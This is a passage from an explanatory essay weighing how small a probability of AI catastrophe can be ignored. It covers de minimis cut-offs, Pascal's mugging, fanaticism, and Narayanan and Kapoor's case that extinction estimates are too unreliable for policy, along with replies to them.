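Garfinkel's estimate and the median sceptic's are above every cut-off in the table. Thorstad's is below the common regulatory level but above Price's standard. The regulatory level was also meant for risks to individuals, such as a chemical that gives each person exposed a one in a million chance of cancer. If a million people are exposed, the expected result is about one case. An AI catastrophe with the same probability would probably not happen, but if it did, it might kill everyone.

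Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that rational people shouldn't use any probability cut-off below which they ignore a risk. Their main objection is that someone has to choose the group the cut-off applies to. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one in a million chance of death, and the people live in 1,000 towns of 10,000. Each town has only a 1% chance of a death, so every town council might call the risk negligible. But across all the towns, the expected number of deaths is about ten, and at least one is almost certain.

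A national regulator could look at the whole population instead, but Lundgren and Stefánsson think it would then also have to consider future exposure and every other chemical that people might introduce. Nobody can do that in practice, and a cut-off was supposed to save work. The same difficulty applies to AI companies, each of which might call its own next model's contribution to the risk negligible even if the industry's total risk is not.

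They also object to ignoring a risk completely. If two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition, someone who treats that risk as zero has to call the paints equally good, although one is clearly better. Similarly, if two ways of training an AI system cost the same and work equally well, even a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion should prefer the safer one.

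Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* still defends cut-offs. It argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat their probability as zero. This is a stronger argument for ignoring a probability of one in a trillion than one of 0.1%, though a sceptic who estimates 0.1% may also be unable to say whether the right figure is 0.05% or 0.2%.

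In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith proposes replacing the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an outcome would be. On his view, a sceptic could justify ignoring AI catastrophe only by showing that it would be sufficiently abnormal, not just improbable. This is hard to judge for a new technology. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) have criticized this version of the threshold as well.

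### Pascal's mugging

A cut-off would at least protect people from Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named after the philosopher Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice its contents. Pascal refuses, because he gives the mugger only a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. If Pascal decides by multiplying rewards by probabilities, he should now hand over the wallet. Lowering his estimate to one in a billion would justify refusing only until the mugger claimed magical powers and offered a large enough reward.

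Philosophers disagree about where Pascal's reasoning goes wrong, because every alternative has implausible implications. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use "recklessness" for the view that a big enough reward, however unlikely, can outweigh any certain benefit. A reckless person would give up 100 more years of life for a one in a trillion chance of an enormously long life, and so would almost certainly die at once. The opposite view, timidity, implies that we should sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends letting tiny chances of enormous value guide our choices.

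Someone worried by a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe doesn't need to take a position on any of this. People routinely act on probabilities of 0.1%. If one flight in 1,000 had a serious accident, there would be about 100 accidents a day, and hardly anyone would fly. The case for acting on this risk also doesn't depend on counting the vast number of people who might live in the future, since a 0.1% chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths among people alive today.

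At a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is eight. Someone who still wanted to spend a large share of the world's income on prevention would have to appeal to the vast number of future people, much as the mugger relies on an ever larger reward. They would also struggle to show that the probability was one in a billion rather than one in a trillion, or that their own policy had less than a one in a billion chance of causing a different catastrophe. Their argument looks much more like Pascal's mugging, though cheap precautions could still be sensible.

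Thorstad's estimate lies between these cases. It amounts to 1,600 expected deaths, enough to justify some ordinary safety measures without counting future people.

An individual's chance of making a difference can be much smaller than the risk itself. If the risk is 0.1% and a donation removes a billionth of it, the donation has only a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests a possible reply in its seatbelt example. The donor could think of the donation as part of a larger effort, and should then ask whether the whole effort is likely enough to help.

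People who say that the risk must be at least 1%, and that this is enough to justify action, also have to give reasons for that number rather than treat it as a neutral starting point. It is 50,000 times Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, calls a similar argument in debates about humanity's long-term future the "nontrivial probability gambit". Instead of answering objections to a claim, people say that it deserves some non-negligible probability and that this is all they need.

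### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

All of the calculations above need an estimate of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use such estimates. They say forecasters can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a reliable theory, or their own judgment.

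Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing similar exists for human extinction from AI. That leaves forecasters' judgment, which people normally trust because of their track record. But a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction from AI, and people can't tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

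Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule. By contrast, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range.

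Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what officials do with these estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

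Like Gold's objection to Hubinger's 10% estimate, this argument counts equally against an estimate of 0.01%. A forecaster's track record can't reveal whether they exaggerate tiny risks, so it can't show that their estimate is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set aside the reasons they might do so because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates.

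Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. A reader of the original essay asked how its authors could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also wanted policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Price argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever "doing nothing" is an option.

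Turning down the $1 billion programme can imply an estimate of the risk. Suppose the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government that would pay $10 million to prevent a death rejects it. That government is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8 million, unless it doubts that the programme would work or objects to it for another reason, such as its effect on liberty. A government that refuses to state a probability still needs one of these reasons to reject the programme.

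In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the consequences of both action and inaction are too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis, and that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and funding for research on AI risks. Someone worried about AI and a sceptic could support all of these without agreeing on a probability. Later that year, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and several people with very different forecasts found substantial agreement on policy priorities.

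Other policies do require a judgment about the risk. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously promoting the open release of AI models, while accepting that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who thought loss of control had a 20% chance of happening would probably reject that tradeoff, while someone who put the chance at 0.01% might accept it.

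In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but say it needs stronger justification when it restricts people's freedom before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals find security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The essay is mainly about people misusing AI, and it doesn't revise their 2024 view of extinction estimates. In an interview with Yascha Mounk (2026), Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them.

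They argue in the May essay that restricting access to advanced AI would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. The value of those months depends on what people would do with them and on how likely a catastrophe is. If the delay removed a hundredth of the risk, it would prevent 16 million expected deaths at the worried participants' estimate of 20%, 96,000 at the sceptics' 0.12%, and 16 at Thorstad's 0.00002%.
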